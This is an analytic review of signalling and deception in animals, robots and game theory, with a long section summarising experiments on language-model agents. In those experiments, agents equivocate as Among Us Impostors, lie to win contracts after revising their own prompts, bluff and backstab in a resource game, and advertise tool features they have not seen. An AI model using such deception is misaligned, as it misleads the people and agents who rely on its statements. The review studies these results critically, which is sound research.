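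The limit also depends on receivers continuing to test the signal. After the fifth night of the moth experiment, every clicking moth was edible until the researchers silenced the moths or brought back the toxic species. Most of the bats still avoided them for the next five nights, because a bat that doesn't bite can't learn that the warning has become false.

Receivers can also become selective without ignoring a signal altogether. Siberian jays sometimes give false warnings to get at a neighbouring group's food. *Who do you trust?* (Cunha and Griesser, 2021) reports playback experiments in which breeding jays fled sooner and stayed away longer after the calls of former group members than after those of neighbours or strangers. Tufted capuchin monkeys often ignore alarms when there is food to compete for (Wheeler and Hammerschmidt, 2012, *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses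 to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*).

### Do honest signals have to be costly?

Another explanation for honesty is that cheating brings no net benefit, even when receivers believe the cheat. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that signals are honest because they burden the signaller. On this view, a peacock's train is believable because only a bird in good condition can grow and carry it. The idea remained contested until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990. According to *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Grafen claimed that any trait that signals quality must be a handicap.

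Later work distinguishes a signal's cost to an honest sender from what it would cost a cheat. Suppose a male gains 10 if a female thinks he is strong. The next table shows what strong and weak males would gain by growing a long train, for different costs. A negative cost means that the train is useful to the male even if no female responds.

| Cost to strong male | Cost to weak male | Strong male's gain | Weak male's gain | Who grows a long train |
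|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 6 | −2 | strong only |
| 0 | 12 | 10 | −2 | strong only |
| −1 | 12 | 11 | −2 | strong only |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | both |

The train is an honest signal in the first three rows, although it handicaps strong males only in the first. In the last row it heavily handicaps every male and reveals nothing. The review *The Handicap Principle* therefore concludes that the handicaps senders actually bear in equilibrium are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. Honesty depends on what a weak male would lose by faking the signal, and a designer can create a similar loss by penalizing false signals.

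In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) prove that honest signals need not be costly in models where quality varies continuously. They look for every combination of signalling costs and benefits that makes the sender want exactly what the receiver is willing to give. They find infinitely many, and in some, honest signals are free or even beneficial to the sender. They also argue that Grafen's model never supported Zahavi's version of the handicap principle, because signals in Grafen's model are efficient, not wasteful, and evolve despite their costs.

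The proof shows that honest signals can exist without lowering the sender's fitness, but not how common they are. To find out, biologists would have to measure how much fitness a cheat would lose, but where honesty is stable there may be few cheats to observe. Floreano's robots are a simpler case because emitting light did not itself lower the fitness of honest or dishonest senders. Shared genes or a shared fate kept their signals honest.

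### Selection and individual learning

Selection can favour honesty that a selfish learner would have no reason to adopt. A robot in a colony of clones can gain descendants by helping another robot feed, even if it feeds less itself. An ordinary reinforcement learner is trained only on its own reward. To produce the same effect, a designer has to add the other agent's reward, as Cao and colleagues did in their negotiation game.

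An evolved response can also persist after it stops being useful. The robots' attraction to blue light evolved when their ancestors flashed at random, and no robot could unlearn it after a fruitless trip. Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues (2020) note in *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* that signalling rules evolved in this way stay fixed once the robots are in use. Babblers, by contrast, began to discount a repeated false alarm within an hour. A population of fixed receivers can therefore remain exploitable for many generations, while individuals that learn may stop falling for the same trick within a day.

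The two processes can also operate together. Some robots continue to learn while they work by copying control settings from more successful neighbours, so behaviours spread by selection, as genes do. In *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025) argue that even a slight mismatch between a robot's own score and the group's success can cause poor communication to spread. Such mismatches are hard to avoid, because calculating each robot's exact contribution means comparing every possible subset of the group, and the number of subsets doubles with each robot added.

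## Games played by language-model agents

Agents built on language models start with words that have public meanings, so a researcher can check a statement against the facts without first working out what the words mean. For example, "I was in the medical bay" is false if the speaker was somewhere else.

A shared language also helps deceivers. The receiver understands the first message, so the sender can mislead it without waiting for it to learn a response.

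An early example is Cicero, a program that Meta's researchers described in 2022. It combined a language model with a planning system to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. In a short news article, *AI Agents Deceived Players to Reach Diplomacy Top 10%*, Cross (2026) reports that Meta designed Cicero to be "largely honest and helpful" and never to betray an ally intentionally. It still broke promises, and it ranked in the top tenth of human players. Cross adds that Cicero never intended to keep those promises. A broken promise harms the ally whatever the intent, but it can't by itself show what the intent was. A planner that recalculates its moves every turn may plan to support an ally, say so, and then find a better move.

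### Vague answers in a game of hidden killers

In the game *Among Us*, players called Crewmates carry out small tasks around a map while a few secret Impostors try to kill them. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had copies of the language model Llama 3.2 play 1,100 text-only games with four to eight players each. When a player reported a body or called a meeting, the survivors spoke in three rounds and then voted in private. The player with the most votes left the game unless there was a tie. The Impostors won once there were as many of them as Crewmates.

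Another model, Gemini, sorted the players' statements by type of deception. Of the statements Gemini classed as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, which is vague language that is technically true but misleading. One example is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." Outright falsehoods made up 2.2% and concealment 0.7%, and the rest were missing or unreadable.

An Impostor can gain from vague messages because undecided Crewmates are less likely to vote it out. Suppose two Crewmates and one Impostor remain, and the Impostor votes against one of the Crewmates. The Impostor is voted out only if both Crewmates vote against it. If each independently does so with probability p and otherwise abstains, this happens with probability p². The Impostor therefore loses 81% of the time when p is 0.9, but only 25% of the time when p is 0.5, where each Crewmate's interpretation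 entropy is at its maximum of 1 bit.

A lie would help the Impostor even more if one Crewmate believed it, because that Crewmate would help to vote out the other and the Impostor would win at once. But a specific alibi may contradict what somebody saw, which would push p towards 1. Unlike the sender in the Signification Game, an Impostor needs its receivers not to act, so leaving them in doubt is enough. This is an inference from the rules, since Milkowski and Weninger did not measure how each statement changed the listeners' votes.

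The 91.2% figure also needs caution. The published categories include no label for honest speech, and Gemini also applied them to Crewmates, who had no murder to hide. About 98% of all statements were directives such as "Let's all check Electrical next," though this figure is uncertain because three runs of the classifier gave the same speech label to only 41% of statements. A directive asserts nothing, so it can't be false, and a classifier limited to types of deception may well label it equivocation. It is safer to conclude that these agents rarely told outright lies than that they equivocated most of the time.

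Equivocation increased with the number of players voted out, with a correlation of 0.56, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. Part of the correlation may instead arise because games with more players voted out have more meetings, and so more statements of every kind.

No type of deception predicted who won. Impostors won most games, but they were no more likely to win when there was more equivocation. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training penalises open falsehoods but not vagueness, so models resort to vagueness even when it helps them little.

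### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, found far more outright lying in contests for a contract. They tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. In one of their 50 scenarios, a client wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. The bidders are a junior developer who charges $3,500 but needs 21 days and a senior developer who needs 10 days but charges $6,500. Neither can meet both limits, and the client knows only what the bidders say. GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor that compared each statement with the bidder's private profile.

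After a five-round session, one bidder learned whether it had won and what the client thought. It then reflected on the result and rewrote its own instructions, while its rival kept the old ones. The bidder could make only one revision. The next table shows the results averaged over the six models.

| | Prompt doesn't mention deception: before | After | Prompt allows deception: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
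| Win rate | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Deception rate (sessions with any false claim) | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Deception intensity (false claims per session) | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Deception density (turns with a false claim) | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Ying and colleagues conclude that competition drives agents towards deception, but their agents were already lying in nearly nine sessions out of ten before they revised anything. Among agents without permission to deceive, the win rate rose about sixfold after revision, while the number of false claims rose by about a tenth. More lying can hardly explain the higher win rate. The agents may have learned to tell better lies or to write better bids.

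The baseline figures, which come from single-proposal contests, are also odd. The client was instructed to name a winner, so the two bidders' win rates should add up to 1, but they add up to about 0.1. Each of these contests has only one turn, so the deception rate and the density should be identical by definition, but they are 0.88 and 0.48. Part of the improvement may therefore come from how the baseline was scored.

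In a smaller test with ten scenarios and three models, the researchers steered the revision with different versions of the advice. One version told agents not to lie because exposure would ruin their reputation, and another told them that ethics came second to winning. With the advice not to lie, Gemini won every contest. Ying and colleagues infer that honesty can win if it comes with enough rhetoric. However, their intensity measure, which counts false claims, rose to between 5.3 and 5.4 per session for Gemini and Kimi, compared with about 3.7 after unguided revision. These agents made more false claims in fewer turns, so their wins are little evidence of how honest agents would fare.

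The deceptive strategies also carried over better to new contracts. Gemini and Qwen won every contest in nine unfamiliar scenarios after deceptive advice, while Qwen won two-thirds after honest advice. The paper calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", but a stable strategy has to survive the other side's response, and the experiment tested only a single revision against a rival that never adapts.

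*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) comes closer to such a test, because it trains both sides. It studies language models that bargain by text with private information, including pairs of agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Training agents for higher bargaining profits made them stronger bargainers but less honest. When buyer and seller trained together, they bargained aggressively, which favoured the seller and left the two sides with less in total than untrained agents had achieved.

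### Why lies suited bidders better than Impostors

A bidder needs the client to take one particular action, so it gains from making a definite claim. The client's prompt strengthened this incentive by asking whether each bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements. A junior developer who said "probably about two weeks" would do worse on that test than one who promised 14 days. A bidder therefore wants the client to be certain (low interpretation entropy), whereas an Impostor can survive by keeping the Crewmates unsure.

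The client also had no way to check a claim, and the contest ended before the winner had to deliver anything. Crewmates, by contrast, could see who was in the same room, and after each ejection the game revealed whether the player had been an Impostor. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) shows how much such information can matter. Its seller agents knew that a car had a transmission fault but didn't disclose it. Buyers alerted to deception by a monitor walked away more often and paid lower final prices than buyers who got no warning. The number of deceptions didn't rise with model size, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

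Bidders could learn from the client's comments, while the players in *Among Us* began each game with the same instructions and ran on a much weaker model. Ying and colleagues compared the same bidder before and after a revision. Milkowski and Weninger compared games that differed in length, number of Impostors and luck, all of which can hide a modest benefit from deception. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so together they support at most the claim that lying benefits the liar more when the receiver has to act on the lie and can't check it, as the seller-and-buyer game would suggest.

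### Broken threats and promises

When agents announce their plans, researchers can compare what they say with what they do. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) placed 20 copies of GPT-5 mini in a network, each with about five neighbours. For up to 40 turns, the agents built up industry and armies, and each could attack one neighbour per turn. Their activity drained a shared stock that represented the biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out. The researchers also deceived the agents by telling them that green industry could restore the stock.

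Before each turn, agents told their neighbours whom they would attack, if anyone. The researchers sorted about 18,700 declarations by what happened next.

| Declared | Did | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | No attack | Honest peace |
| Attack on A | Attacked A | Honest threat |
| Attack on A | No attack | Bluff |
| Attack on A | Attacked B | Diversion |
| No attack | Attacked | Backstab |

When the prompt did not mention lying, 44% of declarations were false, compared with 65% when it said that lying was allowed. Most of the increase came from diversions, which doubled from 17% to 34% of declarations. Backstabs stayed between about 0.4% and 2%.

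Any mismatch counts as a lie in this scheme, even one caused by a change of plan. Suppose an agent with five units of military force declares an attack on a neighbour that has three, and the neighbour responds by building up to six. An attack would now fail, so the agent doesn't attack, and the study records a bluff. But changes of plan can't easily explain the rise from 44% to 65%, because the rules of the game stayed the same. At least part of that rise reflects the permission to lie.

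Bhandary and colleagues interpret the low rate of backstabs as a sign that agents avoid the worst kind of betrayal. But their percentages are shares of all declarations, not just promises of peace. If only 4% of declarations promised peace, a backstab rate of 2% would mean that agents broke half of those promises.

Although many declarations were false, they still changed the outcome. The shared stock ran out in 7% of games with declarations, compared with 40% of games without them. But the average share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%, and the number of attacks rose slightly. Giving agents a record of their neighbours' past truthfulness barely changed the lie rate but made backstabs even rarer.

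In a further experiment, the researchers told agents how much of the shared stock remained. Agents lied about as often as before, in 65% to 70% of declarations, but diversions became less common and bluffs more common, whether the stock had started high or low. This shift, which the overall lie rate doesn't show, could matter to the receivers because a bluff may make a neighbour waste resources on defence, while a diversion leaves the real target unprepared.

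Knowing the level of the stock didn't make agents more careful. When the stock started high, they preserved 57% of it, compared with 73% when they could not see its level. When the stock started low, they fought less but still used it up. Each condition had only five runs.

### Bare numbers as signals

*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can still influence one another when restricted to meaningless symbols. The study used 26,880 games with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3. Two copies of the same model exchanged messages and then chose whether to cooperate. In some games, a message was ten numbers of up to three digits each, with no assigned meaning. The prompts also gave each agent a cooperative or a selfish personality.

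There were four games:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does.
- In the Stag Hunt, cooperation pays best, but only if both cooperate.
- In Snowdrift, each agent would rather the other did the work, but both lose if nobody does it.
- In Harmony, cooperating is always better.

For comparison, other pairs used ordinary English or had no way to communicate. Some agents received an instruction to output a random sequence of numbers, with no mention of a message. In another condition, a computer program replaced the agents' messages with random numbers.

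The researchers measured the entropy of the numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means every symbol is equally common. In one-shot games, GPT-4o's decimal messages scored between 0.39 and 0.50, compared with 0.98 for the inserted numbers. Its attempts at random sequences scored about 0.96. For all four models, the agents' numbers had lower entropy than the inserted ones.

Much of this structure came from the payoffs. In Snowdrift, the most common exchange between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent was ten 3s followed by ten 5s, where 3 was the payoff for mutual cooperation and 5 was the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. The messages usually became even more uniform with repeated play.

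The numbers agents exchanged could have low entropy without being a reliable guide to what the sender would do. In the Stag Hunt, the most common exchange appeared in 18 of 50 games between a cooperative and a selfish agent. The cooperative agent then cooperated in nine of those games and defected in the other nine. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish agent received the start of the Fibonacci sequence, evidently recognised it, and replied by continuing it, but then defected.

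### Whether the receivers were listening

For each combination of model, game, personalities and number format, Buscemi and colleagues calculated the mutual information between the most frequent number in a message and the receiver's choice. In one-shot games, they found a significant link in 21 of 60 combinations when agents meant the numbers as messages, but in none of 53 when a program had inserted them. Chance alone would produce a significant link in about one combination in 20.

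Numbers that agents had produced as "random" sequences showed a link in 23 of 57 combinations. Something in the way a model generates numbers was therefore enough to produce the link, even without an intention to communicate.

Buscemi and colleagues argue that the received message must be responsible, because nothing else the receiver sees varies between one-shot games. But an agent also sees its own message, and the second agent writes after reading the first agent's message. The numbers in the first agent's message could influence both the reply and the first agent's later choice, so the reply and the choice could be correlated even if the first agent ignored the reply. The second agent's response to the first message doesn't have this problem. Substituting messages, as Lowe and colleagues did, would separate the two explanations.

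The direction of the effect on cooperation varied. The next table shows the average cooperation rate between two selfish agents in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | Ordinary English | Decimal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | below 0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.33 | above 0.54 |
| Mistral Large | about 0 | about 0 |

Even noise could change behaviour. Two cooperative Mistral agents cooperated only 59% of the time when random numbers appeared as their messages, compared with 95% under the other conditions. The presence of a strange message seems to have reduced cooperation, although its content made no measurable difference to what the agents did. In a babbling equilibrium, they would have ignored the noise.

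The experiment shows that messages can still carry information when numbers replace words. It isn't evidence that the models invented a secret code, because the prompts told them to send numbers and no pair had to agree on what the numbers meant.

### Lies, errors and assigned roles

A false statement may be a lie, a mistake or an abandoned plan, and the games above only partly distinguish between these. In *The Structure of Deception*, Shi (2026) looked for evidence in the reasoning that models write before they act. In one-shot games, the reasoning before most broken promises showed no sign that the model knew it was breaking one. In repeated games, agents made a private plan before their public announcement, and most deception was premeditated. Recording plans in this way would help to sort GPT-5 mini's diversions and bluffs into lies and changes of mind.

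Shi also ran a simulation in which agents gathered resources and talked freely. Their premeditated deception took the form of strategic silence, which a classifier that reads messages one at a time can't detect. The same limitation may explain why Gemini labelled only 0.7% of the deceptive statements in *Among Us* as concealment.

Ying and colleagues tested whether the bidders lied deliberately by asking them to assess their own statements. After unguided revision, the bidders identified every statement that the auditor had called deceptive. The researchers take this as proof that the lies were deliberate, but a bidder that can see its private profile can recognise a false claim afterwards even if it made the claim by mistake. After the deceptive advice, Gemini and Qwen missed about 30% of their false claims, and some bidders described their tactics as bluffing or following instructions.

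How often agents deceive depends heavily on those instructions. *Among Us* assigns the role of Impostor, and the bidders' only goal was to win. Adding a single passage that allowed deception raised the share of bidders' turns with a false claim from 48% to 67% before any revision. In the numbers experiment, agents were instructed to be convincing when they wrote English messages but not when they sent numbers, which may explain some of the difference between the two. These results describe how a model behaves in a given role under a given wording, not a general tendency to deceive.

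These results also come from older models. Llama 3.2 dates from 2024, and developers have since released successors to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effects of model size and reasoning ability are small and conflicting, so they give little basis for predicting whether the successors lie more or less.

### Agents that trade real goods

Some experiments give largely unmodified commercial agents an ordinary business task instead of assigning them the role of deceiver. *Toolflation* (2026) set up a market of real software tools, in which seller agents wrote tool descriptions and buyer agents chose among them. Each seller described one tool, could see a genuine example of its output, and had only one instruction, to get the tool selected more often. The sellers came to advertise data fields that did not appear in the output they had seen, and buyers who relied on these claims could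 be left with unanswered questions.

Nobody told these sellers to mislead anyone, so the finding supports the idea that competition is enough to produce misleading claims. However, a field missing from one example might appear in another, so an unsupported claim is not necessarily false. *BazaarBench* (2026) uses firmer records, checking agents' claims and actions in a simulated second-hand market against who owns an item, its condition and what the agent has already promised. This catches an agent that sells something it doesn't own, whatever its reason.

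In two trials at Anthropic, agents traded on behalf of real owners. In *Project Deal*, agents posted items on the company's Slack channel, made offers and closed deals without consulting the people they represented. *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the idea under more controlled conditions in six offices. Employees brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their tastes, and sent an agent to trade for them. When the researchers reran these markets with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

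The agents in the book market had little to gain by lying, because their owners were giving the books away. According to Anthropic, the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about the people they represented, not because they traded badly. An agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent that knows its owner this poorly will often misstate what the owner wants, and the other agent can't tell such a mistake from a bluff.

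## Rules and incentives that keep signals honest

If a seller is free to call every item "good", buyers have no reason to believe it and it sells nothing. The seller would therefore gain from anything that made its claims believable. A binding rule, a fine, a certificate or the prospect of future sales can do this by making lies less profitable. These work even if the seller does not care about the buyer, but the buyer does not always benefit.

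### Binding the seller in advance

Suppose the seller uses a machine that labels every good item and half of the bad ones "good". The seller sets it up before seeing any items and can't override it, and the buyer knows how it works. This is commitment, which means that the sender binds itself to a rule before learning the facts. At this rate of lying, a buyer who trusts the "good" label just breaks even. The table shows the outcome if the buyer buys.

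| Seller's position | Items sold | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to say anything | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Bound to full honesty | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bound to call half of bad items "good" | 75% | 0.75 | 0 |

The seller does best by committing to lie about some of the bad items, which leaves the buyer with no gain. Their combined gain also falls, from 1 to 0.75, because the buyer loses 2 on each bad item sold while the seller earns only 1.

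No other rule would lead to more sales. Under any rule, the buyer's estimates of the chance that an item is good must average 1/2, and a sale requires an estimate of at least 2/3. So at most three-quarters of the items can sell, and sales reach that maximum only if the buyer is certain that the rest are bad.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves general results about when someone who must report findings in full can still benefit by choosing how to investigate. In its main example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. A prosecutor who wants convictions chooses how to investigate, but the law requires a full report of the outcome. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, half of whom are innocent,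 although she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Her verdicts are right 70% of the time, the same as if she acquitted everyone.

In this theory, closer interests can also reduce communication, which reverses the pattern in cheap talk. If the buyer loses 1.5 on a bad item instead of 2, the buyer needs only a 0.6 probability that the item is good to buy it, so the seller can call two-thirds of bad items "good". If the loss is 1, the seller can call everything "good" and the buyer learns nothing.

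Commitment fails if the seller can override the machine, since a seller holding a bad item always gains by doing so. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule this out by assuming the sender can't distort or conceal a result once it is known. The buyer also has to know the true rule. A buyer who only breaks even has no protection against a mistake about the rule. If the machine actually passes three-quarters of the bad items, that buyer loses a quarter of a unit per item.

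### Penalties for lying

A fine can work without any advance commitment. Suppose an inspector catches some false uses of "good", so each lie costs the seller F on average, whether or not the item sells. If F is at least 1, lying no longer benefits the seller, so honest talk is an equilibrium and each side gains half a unit.

A smaller fine helps only the seller. In the only equilibrium with sales at F = 0.5, the seller calls half of the bad items "good" and the buyer accepts half of the items called "good". A lie then brings in 0.5 on average and costs 0.5 in fines. The seller earns 0.25 per item and the buyer still gains nothing. If the inspector fines only lies that lead to a sale, a fine below 1 has no effect, because lying is profitable whenever the buyer might buy.

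A flat charge for saying "good" would not help either, because an honest seller would pay as much as a liar. Similarly, a peacock's train would not indicate his quality if it burdened every peacock equally.

When claims come in degrees, a penalty can make exaggeration harmless without eliminating it. Suppose the true state x can be any number, the sender wants an action b above x, and a message m costs the sender k(m − x)². In equilibrium the sender adds b/k to the truth and the receiver subtracts the same amount. With b = 0.1 and k = 0.5, the sender overstates everything by 0.2 and the receiver learns x exactly. The exaggeration can persist even though it deceives no one, because the receiver would still subtract 0.2 from an honest report, so no sender gains by being the first to stop.

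The sender loses b²/k by exaggerating, so a weaker penalty (a smaller k) increases the loss. The loss is 0.02 in the example but rises to 0.2 if k falls to 0.05, because the sender then has to exaggerate by 2. Exaggerating that much also requires a wide enough range of messages. Navin Kartik's 2009 model is a version of Crawford and Sobel's game with a penalty for lying. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) point out in *Truth and Deception* that the model's limited range of messages may prevent full revelation, because senders in the highest states run out of higher claims.

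Bertomeu and Cheynel study how the literal truth can mislead. A job applicant's grades may overstate or understate the applicant's ability, so a penalty for misreporting grades also punishes an applicant who misreports them to correct a misleading impression. Their model penalizes lying and deception separately. The lying penalty, with weight c, grows with the distance between the report and the literally true report. The deception penalty, with weight e, grows with the distance between what the receiver ends up believing and what the sender knows.

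The figures below come from their formulas, assuming that the state and the error in the language each have a variance of 1, the error averages zero, and the sender knows the state exactly. The uncertainty column shows how much of the receiver's original variance remains.

| Lying penalty c | Deception penalty e | Average exaggeration | Remaining uncertainty | Sender's expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
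| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.05 | 50% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 48% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 28% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 1% | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.10 | 1% | 4.18 |

A lying penalty alone reduces exaggeration but doesn't make reports more informative, because the sender passes on all of the error in the language. When there is also a deception penalty, strengthening the lying penalty makes reports less informative, because it pushes the sender back towards statements that are literally true but misleading. Strengthening the deception penalty makes reports more informative and also more exaggerated, though the receiver can predict the exaggeration and subtract it.

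In the last row, as the lying penalty shrinks towards zero, the receiver learns everything the sender knows, but the exaggeration and the sender's losses grow without bound. Bertomeu and Cheynel expect that a sender in this position would refuse to communicate if it could. They prove that, with these two penalties, a very high penalty for deception and a moderate one for lying give the receiver nearly full information with the smallest losses. Adding a third penalty, heavier for claims that are both false and misleading and lighter for harmless falsehoods, can bring the sender's expected losses close to zero.

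These proofs concern equilibria in which reports and beliefs follow linear rules, and they are not evidence about real enforcement. In practice, an authority can compare a statement with the record, but to penalise deception it must also establish what the listener came to believe, which is harder. A perjury case can depend only on whether the statement was literally false, whereas courts that award damages usually ask whether it caused a loss.

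### Proof, and what silence gives away

If a seller can show a certificate of quality that nobody can forge, the buyer doesn't have to rely on the seller's claims. Sellers with good items will show the certificate, so the buyer can infer that a seller who doesn't show one has a bad item.

The argument extends to many grades. Suppose equal numbers of items are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to buyers, who pay what they expect an item to be worth. If no seller showed a certificate, buyers would pay 2.5, so sellers of 3s and 4s would do better to show theirs. Buyers would then expect an item without a certificate to be a 1 or a 2 and pay 1.5, which gives sellers of 2s a reason to show theirs. Only sellers of 1s stay silent, so buyers can infer that an item without a certificate is a 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

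Voluntary disclosure is incomplete if silence has an innocent explanation. Suppose items graded 1 to 4 are equally common, buyers value each at its grade, and half of the sellers in every grade have no certificate. If all sellers of 1s and 2s stay silent, along with the uncertified sellers of 3s and 4s, buyers pay about 2.17 for an item from the silent group. A seller of a 2 therefore does better to hide its certificate. A charge for certificates has a similar effect, even if every seller can get one. At 0.6 each, a seller of a 2 would keep only 1.4 by proving its grade, less than the 1.5 it gets by staying silent.

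Proof also protects the buyer less if the seller chooses the test. A seller that can pick an inspector before it knows the quality of its items would, like the prosecutor, pick one that passes half of the bad items.

Unravelling can also hurt senders who have good reason to keep information private. If buyers could prove how much a house was worth to them, those who valued it least would do so to get a lower price. The seller could then charge more to buyers who offered no proof.

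### Future dealings and sanctions

A seller with no certificate may still be honest to protect its reputation. Suppose the buyer discovers the quality of each item after buying it and never trusts the seller again after a lie. The seller gains 1 unit now by lying about a bad item, but loses an average of half a unit on each later item, so it should stay honest if it expects to offer at least two more. If both sides know which item is last, the buyer won't trust the seller on that one, because the seller has no later sales to protect. The seller then has nothing to lose by lying about the item before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier item, so the buyer won't trust the seller on any of them.

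When each buyer deals with the seller only once, buyers have to warn each other. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a sender can otherwise announce a respectable rule and follow an exploitative one.

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, tested punishment on a larger scale. They took game-playing agents that could not communicate and added a way for pairs of players to make agreements. One protocol let two players agree not to attack each other on the next turn, and the other let them agree on the exact moves both would make. An agent chose its deals by simulating what might follow from each.

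Agents that could negotiate binding agreements won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not negotiate. When agreements were not binding, agents that broke them won two or three times as often as agents that always kept them. The most successful cheats assumed their partner would keep its side of the deal and chose their best move on that basis.

The researchers tried two defences. Some agents refused all further deals with a player that had broken one. This reduced the cheats' advantage and in some groups reversed it. Other agents retaliated for the rest of the game by choosing moves with the highest value of

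own chance of winning − α × cheat's chance of winning

with α set to 1. Suppose one move gives the agent a 20% chance and the cheat 15%, while another gives them 18% and 5%. The agent picks the second move, giving up 2 points to take 10 from the cheat. When most of the seven players retaliated in this way, habitual cheats won less often than the players they cheated.

Kramár and colleagues then tuned a cheat to play against six retaliating agents. It kept every agreement until a breach would bring a large immediate gain and the other players had become too weak to punish it. It honoured 99.7% to 99.8% of its agreements and won only 1% to 1.7% more often than its opponents. It broke agreements late, on average at turn 82 or 93, depending on the protocol, in games that lasted 101 or 110 turns.

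The high rate of honesty is real, but it is weak evidence of how honest agents are in the last few turns, when the threat of retaliation is much weaker. The cheat won about 53% of the games in which it broke an agreement, although some of those wins must be due to its habit of waiting until it was already strong before breaking one.

Retaliation is also hard to sustain because it disadvantages the agent that retaliates. Kramár and colleagues found that agents would have some incentive to stop punishing others or to start cheating themselves, so their population is only close to an equilibrium. Their simulations kept the agents' underlying play fixed. Diplomacy is a favourable case because moves are public and every player can see a broken agreement, but a false claim about private information may never be discovered.

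### Senders that learn how much to reveal

Lin and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learners could find the partly honest rules that theory predicts. In their simplest test, a professor writes references for students, one-third of whom are strong. An employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, and the professor gains 1 from every hire. Without references, the employer hires nobody. The professor's best rule is to recommend all the strong students and just under half of the weak ones.

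They trained some senders under an "obedience constraint", which requires that the receiver never do better by ignoring a recommendation. If φ(a | s) is the probability of recommending action a in state s, and u is the receiver's payoff, then for every alternative action a′

Σ P(s) φ(a | s) [u(s, a) − u(s, a′)] ≥ 0, summing over all states s

For the original seller's recommendation to buy, the left side is 0.5 − q, which gives the familiar limit of q = 1/2. Lin and colleagues found this version too strict for learners, because a receiver can learn from a few bad recommendations to ignore them all. They let signals carry information instead of naming an action, and compared the receiver's response to each signal with its responses to others. They proved that this does not change the best result the sender can reach.

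The next table shows which outcome each kind of training reached in the simulations, with the payoffs that theory gives for it.

| How the sender learned | Outcome | Professor | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From its own reward alone | Employer hires nobody | 0 | 0 |
| From the receiver's feedback, with a method for cooperative teams | Honest references | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| From its own reward, under the obedience constraint | Some weak students recommended | nearly 2/3 | just above 0 |

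The constraint kept communication from failing, but nearly all of the benefit went to the sender. A designer can change that split by requiring each signal to leave the receiver better off by some margin. Larger margins, or heavier penalties for falling short, made the professor (the sender) more honest, until it hid almost nothing.

Lin and colleagues say that learning through repeated interaction removes the need to assume commitment. But the constraint serves much the same purpose as commitment, because it is part of the sender's training and the designer has to calculate it from the receiver's rewards and behaviour. A sender that later learned from its own reward alone would again have an incentive to mislead the receiver.

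The employer could also refuse to hire anyone until the references improved. Lin and colleagues discuss this but did not test it. They cite a proof that finding the sender's best rule against such a far-sighted receiver is computationally intractable in general.

### Paying for advice

Giving the sender a share in the receiver's results is a different way to make it honest. Suppose the original seller takes half of the buyer's gains and bears half of its losses. Selling a bad item then earns the seller 1 and costs it 1, so it no longer gains by lying. If its share is slightly above half, it does better by being honest. The seller then earns a little over 0.75 per item and the buyer a little under 0.25, which is better for both than the partial lie. But a seller that can set the terms will ask for nearly all of the buyer's gains.

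Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, derive the general threshold the share must exceed for full honesty to be the sender's best policy. In the reference-letter game the threshold is 100%, so no contract can help. Their experiments with learning agents confirmed this. The professor averaged 0.54 with free references and 0.55 with contracts, while the employer's average fell from 0.06 to 0.02.

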